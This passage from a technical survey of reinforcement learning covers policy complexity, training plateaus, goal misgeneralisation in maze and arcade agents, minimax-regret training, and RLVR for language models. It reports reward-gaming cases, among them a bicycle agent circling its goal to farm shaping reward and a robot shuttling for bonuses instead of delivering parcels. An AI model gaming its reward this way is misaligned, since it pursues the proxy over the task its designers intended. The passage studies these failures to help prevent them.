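The weight settings near the trained one whose regret is at most ε higher form a region whose volume shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks. For example, if regret grows as w² in a single weight w, the region runs from −√ε to √ε. Its length is 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. A weight that has no effect on regret adds nothing to λ. A λ of 28 is therefore what a network would have if regret grew this way in each of 56 weights and the other weights had no effect.

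To estimate λ, Elliott and colleagues moved the weights randomly around their trained values and multiplied the average rise in regret by 1,000. An estimate of 329 means that regret rose by about 0.33 on average, almost to the level of the corner policy. This disturbance is large enough that the estimates are better for ranking the policies than for giving exact values of λ.

The ranking was clear, with standard deviations of about 6, 47 and 85 around the three averages across the 25 networks. Of these networks, 23 went through all three policies. The estimates rose sharply whenever regret fell sharply, while the overall size of the weights grew steadily. Later in the cheese stage, the estimates gradually fell although the policy hardly changed, so two networks with the same behaviour can differ in complexity. Elliott and colleagues chose α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 for these runs because these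 values most often produced both transitions.

### Regret against complexity

The theory behind the experiment describes an idealised Bayesian learner. It starts with a probability distribution over all weight settings and shifts probability towards those with low estimated regret as episodes accumulate. After n episodes, it favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

n · regret + λ · log n,

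where log is the natural logarithm. Regret counts in proportion to n, while complexity counts only in proportion to log n. A simple policy can therefore win early, even if a more complex one has lower regret.

For example, the corner policy has a λ about 98 higher than the drifting policy. Suppose, purely for illustration, that its regret is 0.01 lower. After 10,000 episodes, its lower regret is worth 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, but its complexity costs 98 × log 10,000, or about 900, so the learner still prefers to drift. After a million episodes, the lower regret is worth 10,000 and the complexity costs only about 1,350. The preference switches where

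n / log n = δλ / δG,

with δλ the difference in complexity and δG the difference in regret. Here the right-hand side is 98/0.01 = 9,800, which gives about 114,000 episodes. With an illustrative regret difference of 0.001, the switch comes at about 1.4 million.

The formula is less accurate with the grid's own numbers. In the table, moving from the drifting policy to the corner policy adds about 700 units of complexity per unit of regret saved, while moving from there to the cheese policy adds only about 540. A learner that followed the formula exactly would therefore never prefer the corner policy and would go straight from drifting to the cheese after about 5,000 episodes, roughly half of a single 9,600-episode update. The real networks drifted for hundreds of updates and nearly always went through the corner policy at this setting.

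So the theory correctly predicts that complexity rises as regret falls, but not how long each stage lasts or which stages appear. Elliott and colleagues claim only the qualitative prediction, and they stress that nobody has yet worked out how their Bayesian learner relates to gradient training. One difference is that the Bayesian learner can shift probability between distant weight settings, while gradient training has to move from one setting to another in small steps.

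The main theorem also needs the restrictive condition that no episode can earn more than the best expected return from its starting state. This holds in the grid, where every move has only one possible result, but fails in most games of chance. If the best available bet pays 1 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise, its expected return is 0.5, but a winning episode earns 1. For plateaus, which are not global optima, the formula also needs a condition on the variance of the regret estimates to hold in each case. The formula leaves out smaller terms, including the effect of the learner's starting distribution, which can matter when n is small.

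Despite these limits, the theory is useful because it suggests that a partly trained policy can be a different policy from the final one, rather than a rougher version of it. The corner policy goes efficiently to the corner and misses the cheese whenever it is off that path. Elliott and colleagues argue that this matters for safety guarantees that assume a near-optimal policy, since a simpler policy with higher regret may still be preferred when training ends.

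### Why gradient training gets stuck for so long

Softmax policy gradient can stay near a poor policy for a long time, even with exact gradients and a separate logit for every action in every state. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) identifies another cause of plateaus, which arises when a learner shares weights between situations and also generates its own training data.

Their smallest example has two situations and two actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in situation 1, action 2 earns a reward of 1 in situation 2, and the wrong action earns nothing. The policy has a separate weight for each situation and a shared weight that favours one of the actions in both. Write J₁ and J₂ for the probabilities of choosing correctly in the two situations, and let x₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) and x₂ = J₂(1 − J₂). With very small steps along the exact gradient, J₁ changes at a rate of

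2x₁² − x₁x₂

and J₂ at a rate of 2x₂² − x₁x₂. The negative term comes from the shared weight, because pushing it towards action 2 helps in situation 2 and hurts in situation 1.

Suppose J₁ starts at 0.1 and J₂ at 0.3. J₁ then changes at a rate of −0.003 and J₂ at 0.069, so the learner gets worse in situation 1 while it improves in situation 2. If J₁ falls to 0.01 by the time J₂ reaches 0.99, total reward rises at a rate of only 0.0002, because the learner has almost nothing left to learn in situation 2 and hardly ever tries the rewarded action in situation 1. At J₁ = J₂ = 0.5 the rate is 0.125, more than 600 times as high.

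Both ingredients are necessary. Schaul and colleagues show that the plateaus disappear if the learner picks its actions uniformly at random, or if it is told the correct action each time, as in supervised learning, even when situations still share a weight. Plateaus also become much less likely if each situation has its own parameters. In simulations that started with low performance, about 20% of ordinary runs crossed a plateau where the total rate was 0.00001 or less. With eight situations and eight actions, the learner went through several plateaus, each exponentially longer than the one before.

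The learner in these examples eventually reaches the best policy, since no other point is stable. But if training ends on a plateau, the resulting policy handles some situations well and others badly. This could partly explain what happens in the grid. The network uses the same weights for cheese in the corner and cheese elsewhere, and once it has learned to head for the corner, it rarely comes across cheese on the far side of the mouse. Elliott and colleagues did not test this explanation.

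### Two reasons to head for the corner

A trained mouse that runs to the corner and ignores cheese elsewhere is an example of goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing the wrong goal. This can happen in two ways in the grid.

With α = 0, the cheese is always in the corner during training. The corner policy and the cheese policy are both optimal, like the two agents in the mazes with red doors, so nothing in the training data favours one over the other. The corner policy does badly only when the cheese is somewhere else. More episodes of the same kind would not help, because the corner policy already has zero regret on them. Elliott and colleagues note that networks trained this way learn to seek the corner.

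With a small positive α, the corner policy is no longer optimal in training, but it is close. Its return is about 0.62 below the best when the cheese can be anywhere, so its regret in training is about 0.62α, or 0.006 at α = 0.01. If the designers then deploy the mouse where the cheese can be anywhere, its regret is about 0.62, a hundred times higher than in training. Here the learner has missed the best policy, and a longer run or a stronger signal from the rare episodes could in principle correct this.

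Elliott and colleagues describe goal misgeneralisation as arguably a case of training favouring a simpler policy over one with lower regret. This description applies only when α is positive, because when α is 0 there is no regret to trade against complexity. In that case, whatever makes a policy easier to learn can determine which one the network learns.

### Coins, gems and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem. The researchers used PPO to train agents on arcade-style games with automatically generated levels. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers placed it at random in new levels, the agent still dodged the obstacles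 but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The behaviour was consistent across ten random seeds.

An agent that ignores the coin can still hit it by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected 59% of the randomly placed coins, while a baseline that moved right and jumped without looking at the screen collected 55.5%. The agent's score is therefore weak evidence that it was seeking coins.

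Langosco and colleagues also tested a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. The agent still went to that corner when they moved the cheese. When they spread the cheese over a region around the corner during training, agents did better in tests. But the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though this already lost them some reward in training. Agents in CoinRun also relied on location, but a little variety helped much more there. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere.

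Another game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent encountered them more often than it earned a reward.

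The value estimates did not predict what the policy would do. Langosco and colleagues found that in CoinRun the critic, the network that estimates expected return, gave its highest values to positions next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When they made the wall permeable, an agent that followed the critic would have stopped at the wall, but the trained agent kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

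### What decides when the data do not

When several policies earn the same reward in training, the network's tendencies and training history help determine which one it learns. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Following either colour or shape would have earned the same reward in training, so both choices were consistent with the training data.

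Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour, 12 on one object and 96 on one object followed by another. They then gave each agent 276 different pairs of objects and recorded which it reached first. The preferences were fairly consistent. A model that gave each object a single score predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores.

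Here shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the yellow gem result. This suggests that these tendencies depend on the particular network and images, so a rule found in one setup may not hold in another.

Agents often kept their goals from the first stage of training through the second, even when the second object differed in both shape and colour. The mazes in the second stage contained only the new object, so an old preference did not reduce the agent's reward and training created no pressure to remove it. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and its preference for the new object's other feature was much weaker than it otherwise would have been. As a result, training on the same two objects in the opposite order could produce different preferences. The reward in the final stage was therefore not enough to predict how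 an agent would behave outside training.

Brown and Young predicted many of these preferences from the training sequence, using a simple model that tracks how much an agent values each feature. But they worked with small mazes and one or two training stages, so the result is only a start towards predicting the goals of larger systems.

### Training for the worst case

When rare levels do distinguish the intended goal from a substitute, designers can make the learner train on them more often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual aim of maximising average return with minimax regret. Under minimax regret, an adversary chooses the levels where the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible return, and the learner tries to minimise that shortfall.

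Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that a share α of training levels distinguishes the intended goal from a wrong one. A policy that pursues the wrong goal can lose at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average regret is at most α. If training guarantees only a policy within ε of the best average return, it can produce this one whenever α is no larger than ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy can be optimal for the wrong goal after deployment and still do badly at the intended one. Their theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, since it does not model which of the acceptable policies a network would learn.

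Minimax regret rules out the corner policy. If the policy can observe which level it is in, a perfect policy has zero regret on every level, so a policy within ε of the minimax optimum has a regret of at most ε on every level and on any mixture of levels after deployment. In the grid with α = 0.01, the corner policy is acceptable if the designers allow an average regret of 0.01. But if the cheese is right next to the mouse on the side away from the corner, the corner policy earns 0 instead of 1. An adversary would choose such levels, and the policy's worst-case regret would be 1.

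The adversary needs to maximise regret, not just minimise the learner's return. Some levels may be impossible to solve, and an adversary that only minimised return could keep choosing those levels, where the learner has nothing to gain.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both aims in three maze games. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, and the wrong goal was to reach the dish. The third used keys and chests. They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1 and tested the agents only on levels that distinguished the goals. Domain randomisation, the ordinary method, samples levels from a fixed distribution. It failed until about 10% of training levels distinguished the goals in the corner and chest games, and about 1% in the dish game. Training for much longer made it slightly more robust in the dish game.

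Two other methods approximated the adversary. PLR stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random changes to the stored levels. In the corner game, all versions of these methods learned the right goal when 1% of levels distinguished the goals, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret values was robust in all three games at every positive α tested.

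With α = 0, the adversary usually had no distinguishing levels to choose from. ACCEL could still prevent the failure if its random changes could create some, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. The new levels add the information missing from the original ones, but the reward must be correct in them. If the reward is wrong in rare situations, an adversary that seeks high regret may give the learner more training on those errors.

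The methods also depend on good estimates of regret. When exact values were unavailable, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the best return the agent had ever achieved on a level, minus its current average. If the agent has never found a good policy for a level, this estimate is low, and the adversary passes over a level the agent should practise. In the chest game, agents rarely earned a high return by chance on the distinguishing levels, and ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. Exact values avoided the problem, but computing them requires solving every level in advance. A graph algorithm can do this for small mazes. For most tasks, the best achievable return is unknown.

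## Language models: rewards that the starting model rarely finds

Language models start reinforcement learning with a large advantage over the agents in mazes and arcade games. Pretraining on large amounts of text has already taught them to predict the next token, or word fragment, so they can give sensible answers to many questions. But they too learn only from what they try, so if a model almost never writes a good answer to a question, training has almost nothing to reinforce.

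### One round of training

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes GRPO, a common algorithm that NVIDIA used to train a small reasoning model. For each question, the current model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and a program or another network scores them. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes tokens more likely in answers with a positive advantage and less likely in answers with a negative one. Clipping limits how far one update can move the policy, and an optional penalty discourages drift from the starting model. The updated model then writes new answers.

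If one answer in a group of eight is right and scores 1, while the others score 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The right answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero.

For mathematics and programming, a program can usually score an answer by checking it against a known solution or running tests on the code. Researchers call training with such scores "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR. For tasks without such a check, the score often comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

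### When every answer gets the same score

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. A group of 8 answers contains a success with probability 1 − 0.9999⁸, or 0.08%. On average, the model must write 1,250 groups before it learns anything from the problem through GRPO. A group of 512 answers contains a success about 5% of the time, but it is 64 times as large, so the model still writes about 10,000 answers per success.

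Better sampling would not fully solve this, because the exact gradient is tiny too. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that, for rewards between −1 and 1, the length of the expected-reward gradient for a question is at most

6 · L · G · σ^(2/3).

Here L is the length of the answer in tokens, G measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's own answers. The average reward does not appear in the bound, so the gradient vanishes whether a model's answers to a question are all equally poor or all perfect.

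Suppose that a question has one correct answer, which earns a reward of 1, and that every other answer earns 0. The expected reward is then p, the probability that the model gives the correct answer, and its gradient is p times the gradient of ln p. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate a supplied correct answer, follows the gradient of ln p without the factor of p. When p is 0.0001, its gradient is therefore 10,000 times as large as that of the expected reward.

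Razin and colleagues looked for this problem in seven text-generation datasets, using two small pretrained models, GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many inputs for which the model's answers earned low rewards that hardly varied. Reinforcement learning changed the rewards for these inputs less than for others. On NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, the correlation between an input's initial reward spread and the change in its average reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning but only 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also did worse relative to supervised fine-tuning in datasets with more inputs whose initial rewards hardly varied.

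Poor exploration could have caused these results, so the researchers ran a second set of experiments that removed it. They trained small networks on classification tasks with so few labels that they could calculate the exact gradient. Each network first learned to spread its probability over several labels per input. The researchers then rewarded a single label, which for some inputs was not among those the network had learned. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning did not reach a high reward on these inputs in a reasonable time, while supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum. The researchers also proved, for a simplified linear model, that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as 1/σ², compared with ln(1/σ) for supervised fine-tuning.

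Higher learning rates, a higher temperature (which makes the model's choices more random) and entropy bonuses did not help on the three affected datasets. A higher learning rate enlarges the updates from all inputs, so inputs whose rewards vary little still contribute almost nothing by comparison. A short supervised phase worked much better. On NarrativeQA, after supervised training on 1% of the inputs with 40% of the usual optimisation steps, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it reached after a full supervised phase. These results cover small and medium-sized models, and none of the rewards came from human feedback.

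### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

The bound also implies that a reward model can rank answers correctly and still work poorly for training a policy. Razin and other colleagues studied this problem in 2025. A simple example shows how a less accurate reward model can produce a better policy.

Suppose every question has one good answer and one poor answer, and the language model starts by choosing each half the time. Reward model A scores every good answer 0.51 and every poor answer 0.50, so it always ranks them correctly. Reward model B scores the good answer 1 and the poor answer 0 on 90% of questions, and reverses these scores on the other 10%. For each question, the policy has one adjustable number, the log-odds of choosing the good answer, and follows the exact gradient with a learning rate of 0.1.

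| Updates | Good answers after training on A | Good answers after training on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 133 | 51% | 82% |
| 13,300 | 90% | 90% |
| No limit | 100% | 90% |

After a few hundred updates, training on B clearly produces a better policy than training on A, despite B's errors. After a very large number of updates, A produces the better policy, because training on B also makes the policy more likely to choose the wrongly rewarded answers.

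In this example, an engineer could fix the problem by multiplying A's scores by 100. GRPO would do something similar automatically when it divides by each group's standard deviation. But the spread of a reward model's scores usually differs between questions, so no single multiplier suits them all. Dividing by a very small standard deviation also magnifies random errors in the scores. The spread also depends on the language model. A reward model that distinguishes well between one language model's answers may give nearly equal scores to another's. Accuracy on a fixed set of answer pairs therefore does not measure how well a particular language model will learn from a reward model.

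### What the drift penalty asks for

So far, the policy has fallen short because training was slow. With a drift penalty, even perfect training would not maximise the reward. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy, normally the starting model. This is the average, over the current policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. Training then maximises

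expected reward − β · KL divergence,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) · exp(r/β),

where r is the answer's reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of exp(1/β).

If the starting model has a 0.0001 probability of answering correctly and β = 0.1, the odds of a correct answer rise from about 0.0001 to 2.2, so the ideal policy is right only 69% of the time. An always-correct policy would have a higher expected reward, but its penalty of 0.1 × ln 10,000 = 0.92 would leave a total of 0.08, compared with 0.12 for the ideal policy.

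| Penalty strength β | Ideal success rate from a starting rate of 0.0001 | Ideal success rate from a starting rate of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 99.6% |
| 0.05 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

If the model at β = 0.1 still succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts after training, its regret under the plain reward is almost 1. About 0.31 of this comes from the penalty, because even the best policy under the penalty would fail about 31% of the time. The other 0.69 arises because training did not reach that policy. More training could reduce only this second part. A smaller β would reduce the first part, but it would not help the model find correct answers.

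Many recent training runs use a very small penalty or none. *Scaling Up RL*, for example, sets β to 0.0001. According to the formula, a penalty this small hardly limits the success rate unless the starting model is astronomically unlikely to produce a correct answer. The formula describes the plain penalised objective, which GRPO does not optimise exactly because it rescales rewards within each group.

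Even so, *Scaling Up RL* reports that the penalty could come to dominate training and shrink the updates. The researchers therefore sometimes replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the model. In the example with β = 0.1, if training reached the ideal policy before a reset, the next ideal policy would have exp(10) times those odds of success, raising the success rate from 69% to over 99.99%. With repeated resets, the penalty still restrains each stage of training but no longer limits how far the model can move overall.

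### Can training exceed the starting model's range?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

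For example, a starting model might solve each of two problems 5% of the time, while the trained model solves one 90% of the time and the other never. The trained model's pass@1 is 45%, compared with 5% for the starting model. But the starting model has the higher pass@k from 14 attempts onward, and at 64 attempts its pass@k is 96%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In mathematics, it compares Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them on every benchmark with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 percentage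 points ahead at 128 attempts.

Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k in mathematics because only the final answer is checked. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one benchmark. The starting model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model had done so for 23 of 25. The same trend appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

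Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each of six algorithms. On test problems similar to the training set, the trained models' pass@1 was 42.6 to 43.9 points below the starting model's pass@256. So even if training could not extend the range of problems the starting model can solve, the trained models would be far from the best policy within that range.

The researchers conclude that current RLVR stays within the starting model's abilities. Their evidence that it generally narrows the set of solved problems is stronger than their evidence that the starting model could already produce every successful line of reasoning. For the second claim, they measured how likely the starting model was to produce the trained model's answers, but only for two problems. A softmax policy also gives every possible answer some probability, so an answer should count as within the starting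 model's abilities only if it is likely enough to be found in practice.

Making a model's existing skills more reliable can greatly increase how often it solves long problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each right 40% of the time, it solves the problem about once in 10,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, it succeeds 35% of the time. None of the steps is new, but the model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise finds that RLVR changes which answers a model gives without changing its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

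### Longer training and broader sampling

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that most models had trained too briefly or with too few answers per question. *Scaling Up RL* describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours. The model's average scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. But these scores measure pass@1 or average reward, so the gains could come from greater reliability and do not show that the model's range expanded. The model often made no meaningful progress on some harder types of puzzle.

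In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had plateaued after 3,000 steps. Another 134 hours of training with 16 answers per question raised its mathematics score only from 61.69 to 62.02, while 123 hours with 512 answers per question raised it to 62.85. Across more than 10,000 test results, broader sampling at equal compute had a statistically clear but small advantage of 0.33 percentage points in pass@1. On a few benchmarks, neither method brought consistent gains. The study therefore shows that some plateaus come from narrow sampling, but it does not show that broader sampling removes the limit.

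Broader sampling can help because an update also changes the probabilities of unsampled answers. Suppose one correct answer has probability 0.1, another has 0.5, and a huge number of wrong answers share the remaining 0.4. If the learner samples only the rarer correct answer and raises its probability, the other answers together must lose some. Under softmax, the common correct answer loses more than the rarer one gains, so the total probability of being correct falls. A larger sample would almost certainly include the common correct answer too. In a simplified setting with a single update and a separate logit for each choice, Liu and colleagues prove that the possible harm from unsampled answers shrinks as the sample grows.

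Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in pass@256 can hide gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on about 7,500 mathematics problems. The trained model could solve some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it could no longer solve a larger number that the starting model had solved. On two harder benchmarks, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th epochs, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

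The count of newly solved problems may partly reflect luck, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will still fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. The researchers' second experiment is more convincing. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the starting model's level on difficult benchmarks.

GRPO would learn nothing from such groups. Chen and colleagues instead give each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group mean, so the update makes every sampled wrong answer less likely. This is the opposite of committal behaviour, and it leaves more probability for answers the model has not yet tried. Their full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), gives most weight to problems with no observed success and no weight to those the model already solves often.

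| Benchmark | Starting pass@1 | BBG pass@1 | Starting pass@256 | REINFORCE pass@256 | BBG pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

BBG avoids the losses of ordinary training, but on three of the four benchmarks it expands the range little or not at all. The gain on AIME 2025 is ten points, or three of the competition's 30 problems. BBG also loses some pass@1. On OlympiadBench, for example, it scored below GRPO's 39.6%. All these results come from one model and one training set.

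*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses occur on problems that the starting model rarely solves. In the paper's simplified model, training can converge on a common wrong approach before sampling the rare correct one. The paper proposes a way to prevent this loss, but does not claim that its method finds approaches the starting model lacks.

Supervised training on another model's answers can supply such approaches. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. The trained model's pass@k was well above the starting model's at every k they tested. Its training data contained examples that the starting model would rarely or never have written itself.

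These experiments show that, in open models with up to 32 billion parameters, standard RLVR often narrows the model's range. They do not show that this narrowing is unavoidable, or how far it extends to much larger models and training runs.

### Entropy collapse

Training also makes a model's answers more alike, which lowers the policy's entropy (zero if it always makes the same choice). Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked it in 11 open models from four families, using three algorithms and no drift penalty. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, the models lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual performance gain. The researchers found that performance R and entropy H closely followed

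R = −a · e^H + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. Since entropy cannot fall below zero, the formula predicts a ceiling of b − a. If it holds, a model that has used up its entropy has little left to gain from more training of the same kind.

Cui and colleagues attribute the fall in entropy to the covariance between an answer's advantage and its probability. Suppose a model chooses between two options with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.33. If training raises the likelier option to 0.95, entropy falls to 0.20. If it raises the rarer option to 0.15, entropy rises to 0.42. A pretrained model's likely choices are often good ones, so most updates reinforce them, which lowers entropy.

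A model that learns to avoid wrong answers must lose some entropy, because it spreads its probability less widely. But without a drift penalty, every way of dividing probability among the correct answers earns the same reward. With a drift penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each correct answer's probability by the same factor, so their proportions stay as they were in the starting model. A collapse onto one method of solution therefore comes from the learning process rather than the objective.

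This matters for regret when other problems require the neglected methods. On a single problem, replacing one correct method with another does not change pass@k, which depends only on the total probability of success. But the network uses the same weights for every problem, so a method that becomes rare on one problem may also become rare on others where it is the only one that works.

Cui and colleagues propose limiting updates on the tokens with the highest covariance, either by clipping them or by applying a KL penalty. According to *Recipe*, a documentation page for the open-source training library verl, the KL penalty raised the average benchmark score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 45.8 under GRPO to 52.2. The two methods helped a 7-billion-parameter model less, with an average gain of 2.0 points.

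More entropy does not always help. In *Scaling Up RL*, one clipping setting kept entropy higher without improving learning. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, but its pass@k improved only slightly. Adding randomness after training cannot restore a solution method that training has made very unlikely.

Results on the drift penalty also conflict. The NVIDIA researchers found that a small penalty slowed entropy collapse and stabilised training. Yue and colleagues found that a penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. The NVIDIA run started from a model that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning, which may explain part of the difference.

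*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models with more severe entropy collapse are more poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence is a worse guide to how often they are right.

### Gains from random or wrong rewards

Even a poor reward may bring out useful abilities that a starting model has but uses inconsistently. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math models improved on mathematics benchmarks when the training rewards were random or wrong. The random-reward result is surprising because a random reward has the same average for every answer, so its expected gradient is zero.

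The rest of the algorithm can still push the model in a consistent direction. With standard clipping, the update stops pushing a token's probability once it has risen or fallen by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit of 1.08, but it can reach the lower limit of 0.72. Clipping therefore blocks some decreases in its probability and no increases, so random rewards can make likely tokens even more likely.

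Whether training on random rewards helps depends on how accurate the model's most common method is compared with its other methods. Suppose a model uses its most common method 60% of the time and gets 70% of those answers right, compared with 40% for its other methods. Its overall score is 58%. If random rewards lead it to use the most common method 90% of the time, its score rises to 67%, although it has learned nothing about mathematics. If the most common method were less accurate than the others, the same training would lower the score.

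Better formatting may also explain gains when the reward is wrong but not entirely random. A checker usually looks for the answer in a particular place, such as a box at the end. Suppose a model solves 80% of problems but puts the answer where the checker can read it only 60% of the time, so it scores 48%. Rewarding correct formatting alone could raise the score to 80%. Chen and colleagues found that a more lenient rule, which accepts a correct answer in any box, improved the starting model's results on every benchmark. They attribute part of the gain from short RLVR training to better formatting and instruction-following.

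Some of the large improvement on logic puzzles in *Scaling Up RL* has a similar cause. The starting model scored poorly even on simple arithmetic and algebra because it put its answers in boxes instead of using the marker the instructions asked for. Training quickly corrected this. The reward was accurate here and users benefited, but the higher score overstates how much better the model became at solving puzzles.

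A rising benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the reward taught the intended skill. Researchers can check by training a copy of the model on random rewards, scoring answers without regard to formatting, and repeating the experiment on a different model family.

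## Rewards adjusted to suit an imperfect learner

When a learner gets stuck while training on the right reward, its designers can change the learner or the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 24 practitioners about the last reward function they had designed. Twenty-two had refined it by trial and error. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent's performance had levelled off too low, and 11 had changed the algorithm or its settings for the same reason. Respondents could choose both answers.

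Weak optimisation can widen the gap to the task indirectly, by leading designers to change the reward. Suppose they start with R = U, so the whole gap is regret, and then edit R until the agent learns something useful. If the edited R has a different best policy from U, perfect optimisation no longer closes the gap, and a better learner may widen it.

### Paying for progress

The usual adjustment is reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* recounts that the agent was rewarded for getting closer to the goal and learned to circle it without ever arriving. An agent can exploit such a reward if moving away is not penalised. If each metre of approach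 earns 0.01, a lap that takes the bicycle 20 metres closer and then 20 metres further away earns 0.2, and the agent can repeat the lap indefinitely.

The delivery robot can fall into the same trap. The earlier bonus of 5 for reaching the door does no harm as long as turning back there ends the episode. But suppose that turning back returns the robot to the junction. With γ = 0.9, going to the ward now earns 5 + 9 = 14, while shuttling between the junction and the door forever earns

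5 + 0.81 × 5 + 0.81² × 5 + … = 5/0.19 ≈ 26.3.

The best policy under the new reward never delivers a parcel. A bonus of 1 would have been safe in this layout. It makes a trip to the door and back slightly better than going straight to the shelf, so the robot starts exploring, but shuttling earns only 5.3, while going to the ward earns 10. Any bonus above about 2.1 makes shuttling the best policy. To choose a safe bonus this way, the designers have to know the layout and work out the best policy, which is what they wanted the robot to learn.

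### Shaping that preserves the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that is safe in any layout. The designers choose a function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

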